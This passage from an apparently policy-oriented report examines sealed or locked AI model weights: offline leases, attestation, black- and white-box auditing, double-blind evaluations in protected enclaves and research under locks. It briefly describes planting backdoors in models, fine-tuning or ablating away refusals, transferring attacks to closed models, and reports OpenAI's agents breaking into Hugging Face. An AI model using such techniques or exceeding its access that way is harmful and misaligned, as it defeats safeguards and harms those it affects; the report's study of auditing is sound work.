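A connected machine can also receive an order to stop. If the software checks for one each day, a cooperative customer's model stops within a day of the order, however long the lease. But a customer who expects the order can disconnect the machine and keep using the model until the lease expires. The developer could prevent this by making the model stop whenever it loses contact, but that would amount to a lease of almost no length and rule out offline use.

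### Closed models on disconnected machines

Google already supplies Gemini on the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud, a set of racks in the customer's data centre with no link to outside networks. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* states that the system does not need to connect to Google, and that new software arrives on a portable drive. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) lists Gemini as available to air-gapped customers, on hardware that Google supplies.

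The customer can use Google's generative models on an air-gapped system but has few rights over them. The *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* provide the generative models on the platform's model API only as part of a "Google-Operated Solution". The customer gets no licence to the models, may reach them only through Google's API and may not download any part of them. Contractually, this is hosted access, even though it takes place in the customer's own building.

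These terms set no maximum number of days offline. The customer may use the service until the contract ends, and must then stop using Google's models and delete them from every system it has access to. Google can also suspend use immediately if the customer breaches the required security measures, or if Google suspects reverse engineering or the development of a competing product. On an isolated machine, people would have to carry out all of these requirements, since the terms describe no way to send a suspension to the software. But if Google's own staff or contractors run the system on site, as the phrase "Google-Operated" suggests, Google might be able to suspend use by telephoning them.

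Cirrascale's product is closer to a locked download. VentureBeat describes a Dell server with eight NVIDIA processors, protected by confidential computing, that Cirrascale or the customer owns and can run offline. It went into preview in April 2026. Dave Driggers, Cirrascale's chief executive, told VentureBeat that the Gemini model exists only in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. Tampering shuts the server down and leaves a marker, and the server then has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. Customers get a new version of Gemini by connecting briefly to Google over a private line or by having Cirrascale replace the whole server.

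Driggers was promoting the product, and the interview doesn't cover how an isolated server gets its model back after a power cut. If memory held the only copy, somebody has to reconnect the machine or deliver a new copy. In that case, the customer can use the model offline only until the next power failure, even if the contract allows longer.

Google's connected version, on which Gemini's Flash models entered preview in April 2026, normally stays in contact with Google Cloud. Google Cloud's *Survivability mode* explains that workloads continue for up to seven days after the connection fails. By default, a machine that restarts during the outage cannot rejoin the others until the connection returns, because it cannot refresh its authentication key. The customer can permit offline restarts in advance, but for at most seven days. Google presents this as protection against outages, not as a means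 of revocation, though for the customer it works much like a seven-day lease. Once the connection returns, the machines send Google some of the logs they stored while offline, including up to four hours of logs from the customer's workloads. Those logs may contain sensitive information, depending on what the customer's software writes to them.

Microsoft sells something close to a one-year lease on its disconnected containers, which are software packages for tasks such as transcribing speech, translating text and reading documents. Customers must apply, and Microsoft accepts only organisations that it regards as strategic customers or partners and that have a reason to be offline, such as a site without internet or a rule against sending data to the cloud. The customer pays for the year in advance and downloads a licence file, which decrypts parts of the software and stops working after its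 expiry date. Trial licences can last three months in total.

If Microsoft decided in February to cut off a customer, an isolated container could presumably run until the licence expired. Microsoft can probably accept that because translation and transcription software does limited harm when misused. A developer would have more reason to insist on a lease of days or weeks for a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, so the most capable models may well allow the least offline use.

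### Which users keep the benefit

A hospital with an ordinary internet connection keeps most of the benefit of private use. Patient records stay in the building and the lease renews in the background. With a 30-day lease renewed daily, an outage of a few days makes no difference. The hospital still depends on the developer's continued permission, but in normal times it would hardly notice. The contract may restrict the hospital more than the lock does. Google's terms for the air-gapped service forbid clinical use of its generative models, leaving tasks such as scheduling, administration and non-clinical research. Ordinary open weights would keep the records just as private, and the hospital would not need a supplier's approval for how it uses them.

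Renewing a lease is harder on a ship. A renewal message is small enough for even a poor satellite link to carry, but the link may fail or the crew may have to keep radio silence. On a 60-day voyage without contact, a model with a 30-day lease last renewed in port would stop working halfway through. The developer could issue a 90-day lease for the voyage, but a withdrawal might then not take effect for 90 days.

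In a disaster zone, power and network connections tend to fail together. An earthquake that cuts off a field hospital may also shut down its server. When the generator starts, the server may be unable to fetch the key it needs to run the model, even with 29 days left on the lease. A developer could avoid this by storing the key inside the sealed hardware until the lease expires, so that the model can restart without a network connection. Buyers who expect emergencies should probably ask whether the model can restart offline before they ask how long the lease lasts.

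When one government deliberately cuts off another state, the outage has no known end. A longer lease would only delay the model's shutdown. Preventing it would take a permanent key, which makes revocation impossible.

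## Auditing a model whose weights cannot be read

An audit of an AI model is a structured test, usually by someone other than the developer, of whether the model meets some standard of safety, fairness or honesty. An auditor may want to know whether a model is the same one tested earlier, how it behaves, what happens inside it, or what it could do if someone modified it. A sealed copy on the auditor's own machine works well for checking the model's identity and behaviour, sometimes better than a hosted service, but poorly for studying its internal workings or the effects of modifying it unless the developer helps.

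### Identity

A test result is useful to a hospital only if the hospital runs the model that the auditor tested. With published weights, anyone can check this by comparing the file's cryptographic hash with the hash of the tested version. A hash is a short string that changes if even one weight changes. Users of a hosted service have no file to hash, so they normally have to trust the provider.

A customer cannot hash the decrypted weights of a sealed model and must rely on attestation instead. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes the hash of the next layer before handing over control. The chip signs a report of these hashes with a key that its manufacturer can vouch for. The customer supplies a random number that the report must contain, so that an old report cannot be reused, and compares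 the hashes with the expected ones. Matching hashes show that the software is unchanged but not what it does, so Trask and colleagues also want reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the public source code and get an identical file.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extends this method to the audit result. A trusted execution environment runs the test and signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to the score, and a public log stores the statement. When a user later starts a session, another protected environment hashes the model that the provider loads and stops if the hash differs from the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed record of the prompt, the model and its score, which the user could show to a regulator if the audit had missed something. A sealed download could carry the same guarantee, which an ordinary hosted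 service does not offer.

The scheme is weakest where it lets a developer submit a quantized version for testing and use attestation to prove that it came from the full model. Schnabl and colleagues treat the result as a valid approximation for the full model, but in their own trial, a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights scored 51.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the 16-bit version scored 58.9%. The two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in. Although the proof of origin is sound, a user of the full model would still be relying on an audit of a somewhat different one.

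Behavioural tests cannot replace an identity check. Help Net Security quotes guidance on open-weight models that Microsoft and NVIDIA published in October 2026: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." Fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without affecting its performance on ordinary tasks, so an altered copy may pass the usual tests. The two companies advise buyers to verify a signature first and to record the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk. In an experiment by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe, changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters was enough to plant a lasting backdoor. Comparing the hashes of the tested and delivered files would expose such a change, but it would miss a backdoor created by the developer's own training, because the two files would match.

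### Behaviour

For behavioural tests, a sealed local copy is almost as good as open weights. The version stays fixed, so a second auditor can repeat the test on the same model. The questions also stay private if the sealed software sends nothing back. This matters because a model trained on the questions gets an inflated score, and Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models.

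The number of tests matters for rare faults. Suppose a fault appears in a fraction $p$ of conversations, and the auditor samples $n$ conversations at random. The chance of missing it every time is

$$(1-p)^n,$$

which falls below 5% when $n$ is about $3/p$. A fault that appears once in a hundred conversations takes about 300 tests to find with 95% confidence, and one that appears once in a million takes about three million. On the auditor's own hardware, three million tests cost only electricity and time.

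A cap on queries, which owners may want so that customers can't reconstruct the model, could make the larger test impossible. Contract terms can also restrict an audit. Google's terms for air-gapped Gemini let the company suspend a customer it suspects of reverse engineering, and three million unusual prompts might look like that. A buyer who plans to audit the model should probably ask for a written exemption.

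*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the best case for black-box testing. It argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit and has its own merits, because the auditor tests the actual system, the method works regardless of the system's internals, and the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators currently get only black-box access. A locked release would therefore give auditors at least as much access as they usually get to a closed model, though less than open weights would.

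### Internals

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) consider that minimum far too low in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. A black-box test can prove that a fault exists by triggering it, but no finite number of queries can rule one out without further assumptions. The results depend on which questions the auditor asks, and a developer that knows the questions can train the model to pass without fixing the underlying flaw. The auditor also cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, because language models' explanations tend not to match their actual reasoning.

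White-box access gives the auditor stronger tools. A gradient measures how a small change in the input would change the output, so an auditor can use gradients to guide the search for failures instead of guessing which inputs to try. Auditors can also alter the model's intermediate values directly, which may expose backdoors and other failures that are hard to trigger with text. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With only black-box access, the auditor has to collect answers and look for pandering, but white-box access also lets the auditor train a classifier to distinguish conservative users from liberal ones using the model's internal values. If the classifier fails, the model probably cannot adapt its answers to users' politics.

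None of this requires the auditor to take a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues call access "de facto white-box" when auditors can run any procedure on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. A lock allows such access if the sealed software includes an interface for audits. The table applies their classification of techniques to a sealed copy.

| Technique | Sealed copy, no audit interface | Sealed copy, full audit interface | Open weights |
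|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions and hand-written attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks developed on another model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks guided by the probability of each word | Only if the software reveals it | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks guided by gradients | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks on intermediate values | No | Yes | Yes |
| Interpretability tools | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | No | Yes | Yes |
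| Copying the weights | No | No | Yes |

Auditors who cannot read a model's weights can develop attacks on an open model and then try them on the closed one. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found this way. The method works only while other developers keep publishing readable weights.

Current locks are built to keep weights secret, and an audit interface would have to be added. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that a trusted execution environment disables the breakpoints, traces and performance counters that a machine's owner could otherwise use to monitor the computation. Their design does not cover interpretability research. An audit interface would also have to restrict what it returns. Casper and colleagues warn that an auditor who receives certain combinations of weights and internal values may be able to reconstruct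 the weights. They propose that developers could object to particular requests and that someone should settle the dispute, but they do not say who.

In the later paper *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what an auditor loses without access to a model's internals. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit, and varied how much of the model each probe could access, how many queries it got and the probe's size. They scored two of the tasks by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random bad case above a random good one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

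- **Fairness.** The probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Internal access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes of at least moderate size.
- **Manipulation.** The probe had to notice when a developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. With only the final prediction, it did no better than guessing. Full access to the internals raised the average score to about 0.7.
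- **Lies.** The probe judged whether replies from four language models, with 24 to 72 billion weights, were lies. With 3,000 transcripts and no view of the internals it scored 0.90 on average. With 100 transcripts and the internal layer nearest the output it scored 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and that layer it scored 0.98. Deeper layers added almost nothing.

For fairness audits, a sealed copy with unlimited queries should be nearly as good as readable weights. Attestation is another partial solution to manipulation, because a developer cannot swap answers if the auditor has read the software and knows it is running. The result on lies suggests that an interface exposing a single layer might give auditors most of the benefit. However, probes that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on averaged only 0.67 on other kinds, and for one kind, more access made them slightly worse.

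These results weaken the general claim that more access improves audits, but they do not refute Casper and colleagues. Goyal and colleagues describe their scores as a lower bound on what auditors could achieve with the same resources. Their probes also used internal values, whereas much of the earlier argument concerns fine-tuning and gradient-guided attacks.

### Modification

The strongest demand for full access comes from people who worry about how users will modify a model after release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* ranks full-access audits and removing dangerous material from the training data as the two most important ways to manage the risks of open weights, though this ranking is the best guess of the institute's technical staff. In a full-access audit, the auditor has the weights and tries to make the model as dangerous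 as possible, usually through adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the model on harmful examples until it stops refusing. The institute reasons that input-output tests measure only the model as released, not what users could turn it into.

Developers have rarely reported results from adversarial fine-tuning before release. Casper and colleagues, in their later paper on open-weight models, knew of only one frontier open-weight model with such published results, OpenAI's gpt-oss. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a newer case, in which the company fine-tuned its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests and then tested them on chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber tasks. The altered models gave no more help than existing open-weight models, so the company considered the release unlikely to add material risk.

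These tests matter less if users cannot fine-tune the model. A hospital employee with a sealed copy cannot train away its refusals, so the auditor can focus on the model as delivered. But the tests are still useful even if the lock works. Casper and colleagues point out that fine-tuning reveals knowledge that safety training has hidden without removing, and a clever prompt can sometimes bring out the same knowledge. Some locks will also permit fine-tuning through approved software, and researchers have already undermined safeguards through hosted fine-tuning services.

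Users can also extend what a model can do without changing its weights. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, a model trained to have no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when the prompt included a relevant textbook or paper. Users could put the same material in a sealed model's prompt, so any auditor with a copy can test for this without an audit interface.

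The lock may also fail, which would let a thief fine-tune the model like any other. An adversarial fine-tuning test estimates how dangerous the model could then become. If a model would be very dangerous without its safeguards, even a small chance of someone extracting the weights could justify the test.

A developer could run this audit once, before sealing the weights, or invite someone else to do so. Attestation would then tie the result to every sealed copy of that version. The drawback is that attack methods improve. A researcher who invents a better attack can immediately try it on an older model with open weights, but the owner of a sealed copy would have to ask the developer to repeat the audit.

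### Audits inside a protected environment

According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), either the evaluator previously had to show the developer its questions, or the developer had to hand over its weights. A trusted execution environment lets both sides keep their material secret. Each party checks the attestation, and then both load their material in encrypted form. The environment runs only code that both have approved, then shuts down after releasing the result they agreed on in advance, which can be a single score.

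An early trial in 2024 mainly tested whether two organisations could agree on the procedure. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how the non-profit OpenMined, the UK institute and Anthropic used an NVIDIA H100 processor to test GPT-2 on five rows of a public biology dataset. GPT-2 is a small public model and stood in for a secret one. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time writing and approving the computation.

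Schnabl and colleagues' prototype used a more capable model, the 4-bit Llama 3.1 mentioned above, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It ran on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud, without a graphics processor, and the cost was high.

| | Protected environment | Same number of cores, unprotected | Graphics processor, unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the model | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
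| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |

The protected run cost 2.2 times as much as the unprotected one on the same number of cores, mostly because it needed a larger machine. By Schnabl and colleagues' prices, it cost about 48 times as much as a run on a graphics processor. The figure of 21.7 times that they report is for the unprotected run. At 1.84 tokens per second, 500 answers of 100 tokens each would take about seven and a half hours, compared with about four minutes on the graphics processor.

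Protected graphics processors avoid most of this slowdown. NVIDIA's tests found only a small loss of speed, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives similar figures. Schnabl and colleagues also noted that model size was limited because protected environments did not support several graphics processors at once. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation encrypts the links between processors (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026), so a protected environment can now hold a model too large for a single processor.

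In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first trial with real secrets on both sides. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud. AVERI, an institute for AI auditing, tested it with AILuminate benchmark prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers themselves, so the answers left the environment as well as a score, but only AVERI received them.

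Both parties may also want to hide some of their code, which makes the code harder to approve. Trask and colleagues would let each side hide parts of its code if a program confirms that those parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The Gemini trial did not fully achieve this, because Google's software contained proprietary components that the team could not replace in time. Nobody outside Google could check all of the software, and AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing this. Outsiders also could not reproduce the operating system's builds, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. The set-up therefore protected well against test questions leaking into training by accident, but much less well against deliberate cheating by Google, which supplied the cloud, the code that outsiders could not check, and the verification.

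The AILuminate test was behavioural, but code that examines a model's internals could run in the same way. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes letting a client's program read the parameters inside the protected environment, recompute samples of a training run or an answer, and release only the result. A sealed model on a customer's machine already runs in such an environment. The customer can query the model without permission, but would need the developer's approval to run code that accesses the weights.

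### Approved and uninvited auditors

Defenders of open weights object to that need for approval because published weights let anyone audit a model, including people the developer would never have chosen. Thinking Machines credits open weights with the discovery that safety training is shallow, since researchers could remove a model's refusals by altering a single direction in its internal values. Casper and colleagues mention the independent safety research that followed the release of DeepSeek's R1 model.

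Invited auditors depend on the developer's goodwill. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that they still get inconsistent access, limited information that they often cannot verify, and only days for work that needs weeks. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate. Goyal and colleagues write that the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

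You cannot tell from a model's weights alone what it will do or what data it was trained on. F5 Labs researchers quoted by Help Net Security note that developers of open-weight models mostly keep their training data secret and that nobody can guarantee the integrity of the training process. ProjectDiscovery's researchers hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open models and wrote that "almost nothing you run today would notice" such an attack. An invited auditor may get to see the training data, the code and the developer's internal test results, which someone who only downloads the weights does not have. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who were able to find child-abuse material in widely used training datasets because they had the data.

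Simple arithmetic shows when numbers can make up for this. If each of $k$ auditors independently has a chance $q$ of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is

$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

One invited expert with a 50% chance of finding the flaw is then equivalent to about 69 strangers with a 1% chance each, and a popular open model attracts far more than 69. But if no existing tool can detect the flaw from the weights, each stranger's chance $q$ is zero, and adding more strangers doesn't help. The formula also overstates the strangers' combined chance, because people who use the same tools tend to miss the same things.

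The reply therefore shows that a thorough audit needs more than readable weights, but it doesn't show that invited auditors can replace everyone else. Uninvited researchers can also publish findings that the developer would rather suppress, which is harder for an auditor who hopes to be invited back. A locked release preserves some of this independence because, if the licence allows it, anyone who can get a copy can test the model's behaviour uninvited and publish the results. To allow tests of the model's internals, the developer could give up some discretion by promising to run any test that passes an automatic check, similar to the one Trask and colleagues designed for hidden code. That check would also have to limit what the test reports, since enough numbers about a model's internals could let someone rebuild the weights.

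## Research and adaptation under a lock

Auditors can learn a good deal from an unmodified model. Researchers more often change the model, for example by training it on new data, shrinking it or combining it with another one. A lock prevents any change the developer has not approved. How much research remains possible therefore depends on which changes the sealed software can make for researchers and on what they may take away and publish.

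### Eight uses of a model

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counts what scientists do with published weights. The researchers chose eight families of open models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Llama 3 (2024), and for each family took up to 100 of the most cited papers that named it in the title or abstract. They excluded papers that only mentioned or prompted a model. That left 258 papers, including 16 duplicates, whose research required the weights.

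For comparison, they reviewed about 200 papers on closed models. In 129 of these, researchers used GPT-4 or Claude 3, always by prompting and never by fine-tuning. A separate search found eight papers in which researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 through OpenAI's API.

Miller and colleagues compared open models with hosted ones and did not consider locks. The last column of the table is therefore this report's inference from how locks work. A paper can count under more than one use.

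| Use | Papers in the sample | Needs weights today | Under a lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 174 (67%) | Mostly | Possible if the developer cooperates |
| Examination of the model's internals | 27% | Mostly | Possible if the developer cooperates |
| Compression | 27% | Yes | Possible if the developer cooperates, unless the lock blocks it by design |
| Modification of how the model computes | 16% | Yes | Possible if the developer cooperates |
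| Continued pretraining on general text | About 8% | Yes | Possible if the developer cooperates |
| Combination with other models | About 8% | Yes | Possible if the developer of every locked part cooperates |
| Hardware benchmarking | 3 papers (1%) | Yes | Impossible on hardware that the lock does not support |
| Prompting | Left out of the open-model sample | No | Unaffected, unless the lock caps queries |

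The percentages do not measure how much of all research a lock would hinder, because the sample excludes papers that only prompted an open model. A doctor who tests a chatbot on case notes, for example, probably does not need the weights. The sample also consists mostly of computer science and AI papers, and all the papers date from 2019 to 2024.

The boundary between the categories also moves, because some methods count as needing weights only until a provider supports them. While Miller and colleagues were classifying papers, OpenAI's API did not offer direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, so they counted it as needing weights. By June 2025 the API offered it.

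Prompting may work better on a sealed copy than on a website. One team in the closed-model sample tested GPT-4's mathematics through OpenAI's web interface. They had no official information about which version they were testing, and they could not set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. A sealed copy stays the same version, and researchers could set the temperature if its software exposed that setting.

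A lock can prevent hardware benchmarking on some devices. One team ran compressed models on two Xiaomi phones to show that a large language model could work on such a device. If the lock requires a trusted execution environment that the phone lacks, researchers can't run this kind of test even with the developer's approval. They could still measure the model's speed on supported machines.

The other six uses are possible in principle because the software can change weights without showing them to anyone. It could prune a model by removing some of its weights and keep the smaller version sealed. Clifford and Saravanan's hardware lock would prevent quantization, another kind of compression, since they tried to make a model incompatible with it. Distillation is harder to permit. The form that needs weights trains a small "student" model on a large model's internal values. If the student left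 the protected environment in readable form, the researcher would have an unlocked model with some of the original's abilities.

Locks can also make it harder to combine models. Researchers at Cairo University joined an image model trained on chest X-rays to a language model to draft radiology reports. If different companies had locked the two models, both would have had to approve the joint software.

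Researchers who modify a model often need to write new code. In 2022 university researchers published an attention algorithm, tested on GPT-2, that lets a model process long texts with less memory. At least seven other papers in the CSET sample used it. In a design like NVIDIA's, any relevant change to the sealed software blocks release of the keys, so every team would have needed the developer's approval before its first experiment.

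A lock almost always rules out publishing the changed model in usable form. NVIDIA researchers compressed a Mistral model from 12 billion weights to 8 billion and released the new weights. The Cairo team also released its model. If the original models had been locked, both teams could still have published their methods and scores, but other people would have needed the original developer's permission to run the changed models.

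Developers may not offer the cooperation that six of the eight uses require. Miller and colleagues attribute the limits of today's APIs to concerns about intellectual property, competition and revenue. A developer would have the same concerns about a sealed copy held by a university. Universities would be hurt most without that cooperation, since 87% of the open-model papers had at least one author from an educational organisation, and such organisations can rarely afford to train a large model.

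### Controlled fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the most common use in the sample and probably the easiest to reconcile with a lock. In controlled fine-tuning, the user's data enters a protected environment and the changed model stays sealed. It could work as follows:

1. The environment starts and supplies attestation to the developer and the user.
2. The developer's key holder releases the key, and the environment decrypts the weights.
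3. The user encrypts the training data so that only this environment can read it.
4. Training software that the developer has approved changes the model.
5. The environment encrypts the changed weights before storing them, and the user can run the new model under the same lock.

If the software sends no reports, it keeps the user's data from the developer as well as the weights from the user. Hosted fine-tuning protects only the developer, because the user has to upload the training data.

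| | Free fine-tuning of open weights | Hosted fine-tuning | Controlled fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may refuse a change | Nobody, apart from legal limits in the licence | The provider | The developer, through the software it approves |
| Who sees the data | The user | The user and the provider | The user |
| Who chooses the method | The user | The user, from the provider's menu | The user, from what the software supports |
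| Whether the user can share the result | Yes, if the licence allows it | Only through the provider | Only as a sealed file that needs a key |

A training API can leave researchers with few choices. In June 2025, according to Miller and colleagues, OpenAI let users pick one of three training methods, set three parameters and upload at most 512 MB of data unless it agreed to more. Users could see the model's error and accuracy during training, but not what was changing inside it. Researchers at the University of Virginia and Princeton could not have used such an API to test the simpler method they invented for aligning a model's behaviour. They tested it on two open models, and other teams could then compare it with rival methods.

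Controlled fine-tuning keeps data private from the developer, which conflicts with the vetting of changes that Shevlane had in mind. Software inside the environment could screen the data instead, but that would not be enough. Miller and colleagues describe a study in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API. A handful of hostile examples weakened the model's refusals, and so did a harmless dataset of more than 50,000 examples, which a filter for harmful data would have passed.

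The developer would therefore also want to test the changed model. An automatic test could run inside the environment and block any version that failed, and only the result would need to leave the machine. But the test will sometimes reject legitimate work. A poisons unit might train a model to discuss lethal doses frankly and find that the new version fails. To appeal, its staff would probably have to show the developer the data that the arrangement was meant to keep private.

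### Apple's adapters

Apple offers a real case of adaptation that depends on a developer's continuing support. The company puts a language model on its phones, tablets and computers, and until recently it let makers of apps train adapters for that model. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* explains the method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains small additional matrices. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the adapted model uses

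$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and $r$ is small. Training changes only the $r(m+n)$ numbers in $B$ and $A$. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and $r = 16$, that is 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

App makers downloaded a toolkit containing model files and trained on their own Mac or Linux machines rather than in a sealed environment, so they didn't need to send Apple their data. Apple suggested 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and at least 5,000 for a complex one. App makers needed Apple's permission, called an entitlement, to deploy the resulting adapter in an app, but not to train it or test it locally.

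An adapter corrects one specific $W$. If Apple replaces $W$ with the weights of a new model, there is no reason to expect the old correction to work. According to Apple's documentation, quoted in Crosley's *Foundation Models Custom Adapters* (2026), each adapter works with a single version of the system model, and an app produces an error on a device without a compatible adapter. App makers had to retrain their adapters for every new version, on Apple's schedule. When Crosley wrote in May 2026, Apple was still promising a new toolkit for each model update.

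Apple then ended the programme. According to the toolkit's page, version 26.0.0 is the last release and does not work with version 27 of Apple's operating systems. In the Apple developer forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, an app maker who used adapters asked when the next version would come. Someone who could evidently edit Apple's page replied that Apple no longer supports adapters as of version 27. App makers can rewrite their prompts for the new model, but they have no official way to carry their adapters over.

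Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* lists three versions of the model: one for systems 26.0 to 26.3, one for 26.4 and one for 27.0. But the toolkit's page lists only one full release for all of version 26, so it is unclear whether adapters trained for the first model still worked after the 26.4 update.

Apple's model runs locally, but routine system updates replace it, so app makers cannot count on the stable version or unrestricted fine-tuning that Solaiman and colleagues attribute to local hosting. Those benefits come from controlling the copy. An app maker with published weights could keep using an old adapter as long as it kept the matching model.

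In another forum thread, *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, someone who appears to be an Apple engineer called the toolkit deprecated and recommended Core AI. Apple's *What’s new in AI & machine learning* presents Core AI as a way for app makers to bring their own models to the device. App makers who still want a specialised model can therefore use one whose weights they hold.

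### A lock that survives updates

Apple's adapters failed because the base model changed. When a lock is built into the weights, fine-tuning can instead destroy the lock. AdaLoc is meant to prevent this by confining authorised updates to a small set of influential weights.

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* describes how it works. In each layer, AdaLoc ranks the model's units by the total size of their weights and takes the top 5%. The positions of these weights form a set $S$, and the key is the list of positions and values

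$$\kappa = \{(i, v_i) : i \in S\}.$$

AdaLoc locks the model by setting every weight in $S$ to zero and unlocks it by writing the values back. An update changes only the weights in $S$, so the owner needs to send authorised users just a new key.

AdaLoc's designers tested it on six image and language benchmarks, using three image models and three language models. With the key, the models performed at least as well as they did after fine-tuning all the weights. Without it, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 1.02%, about what random guessing among the test's 100 image categories would achieve. Earlier locks left unauthorised users with up to 87.01% accuracy.

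The evidence that the lock works is mainly experimental. The accompanying theory shows that zeroing a fraction $\alpha$ of the weights in each of $L$ layers scales the main term in a bound on the variance of the model's outputs by at most

$$(1-\alpha)^L.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 12 layers, this is about 0.54. More than half of the variance can therefore remain, so the guarantee alone does not make a model useless, although the actual loss can be much larger than the guaranteed loss.

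AdaLoc's design also assumes the attacker is a thief who has the locked file but not the key. The key consists of the missing weights, so anyone with the file and a readable key has the whole model. AdaLoc can therefore restrain a customer only if protected hardware holds the key. Its designers treat such hardware as a complement to AdaLoc and assume nobody breaks it.

AdaLoc would make controlled fine-tuning more convenient for researchers but would not give them more freedom. It was tested on much smaller models, but if it worked on a model of 70 billion weights stored at two bytes each, a new key would take up roughly 7 GB instead of 140 GB. Good results on individual tasks do not show that changing 5% of the weights would be enough for continued pretraining, which usually changes all or most of them.

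### Sending the experiment to the model

Researchers can examine a model without changing it, but they need to see values that a lock hides. Shevlane proposed that a researcher write an automated analysis tool and send it to the developer, who would run it on the model and return the results. Alternatively, trusted researchers could get deeper access if they agreed not to reveal anything that would help others rebuild the model. He left open how detailed the analysis could be, for example whether researchers could study single neurons or only the broader activity of each layer.

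For a 2023 study of what access researchers need, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager reviewed published safety research and conducted interviews. They found that insufficient access often limits research and that the access required varies greatly between fields, which is a reason not to rely on a single standard interface. Researchers studying bias may need only many answers and their probabilities, while those studying a model's internal mechanisms need to read and alter values in the middle of a computation.

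The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded service at Northeastern University in the United States, already lets researchers experiment remotely on the internals of large models. Researchers write an experiment on their own computers, and the service runs it and returns the results. This shows that such remote experiments are practical. But the models it hosts have open weights, so the service mainly saves researchers the cost of hardware, and it does not show that a developer could allow these experiments while keeping the weights secret.

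Several examination studies in the CSET sample would suit this arrangement. One team visualised and manipulated a model's attention, the part of the computation that relates words to one another, to study how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. Another traced how the feed-forward layers build up a prediction. Researchers could run either analysis on a sealed copy on the university's own machine, if the developer had approved the code.

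Keeping the weights secret would mean limiting how much data researchers could export. Suppose each layer of a model with 70 billion weights produces 8,192 values for every token, at two bytes each. Saving one layer's values for a million tokens takes about 16 GB. The weights take up 140 GB, so one layer's values for about 8.5 million tokens would take up as much space. A cap strict enough to rule out copying the weights would also stop researchers from exporting internal values on this scale. They would have to do the statistics inside the environment and take out only summaries.

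Requiring approval for each new piece of code works for a researcher who knows in advance what to measure. Exploratory work is harder, because each result suggests the next experiment. If each approval took a day, 100 successive experiments would take more than three months. A list of pre-approved operations would help with routine steps but not with new methods, which are much of what this field produces.

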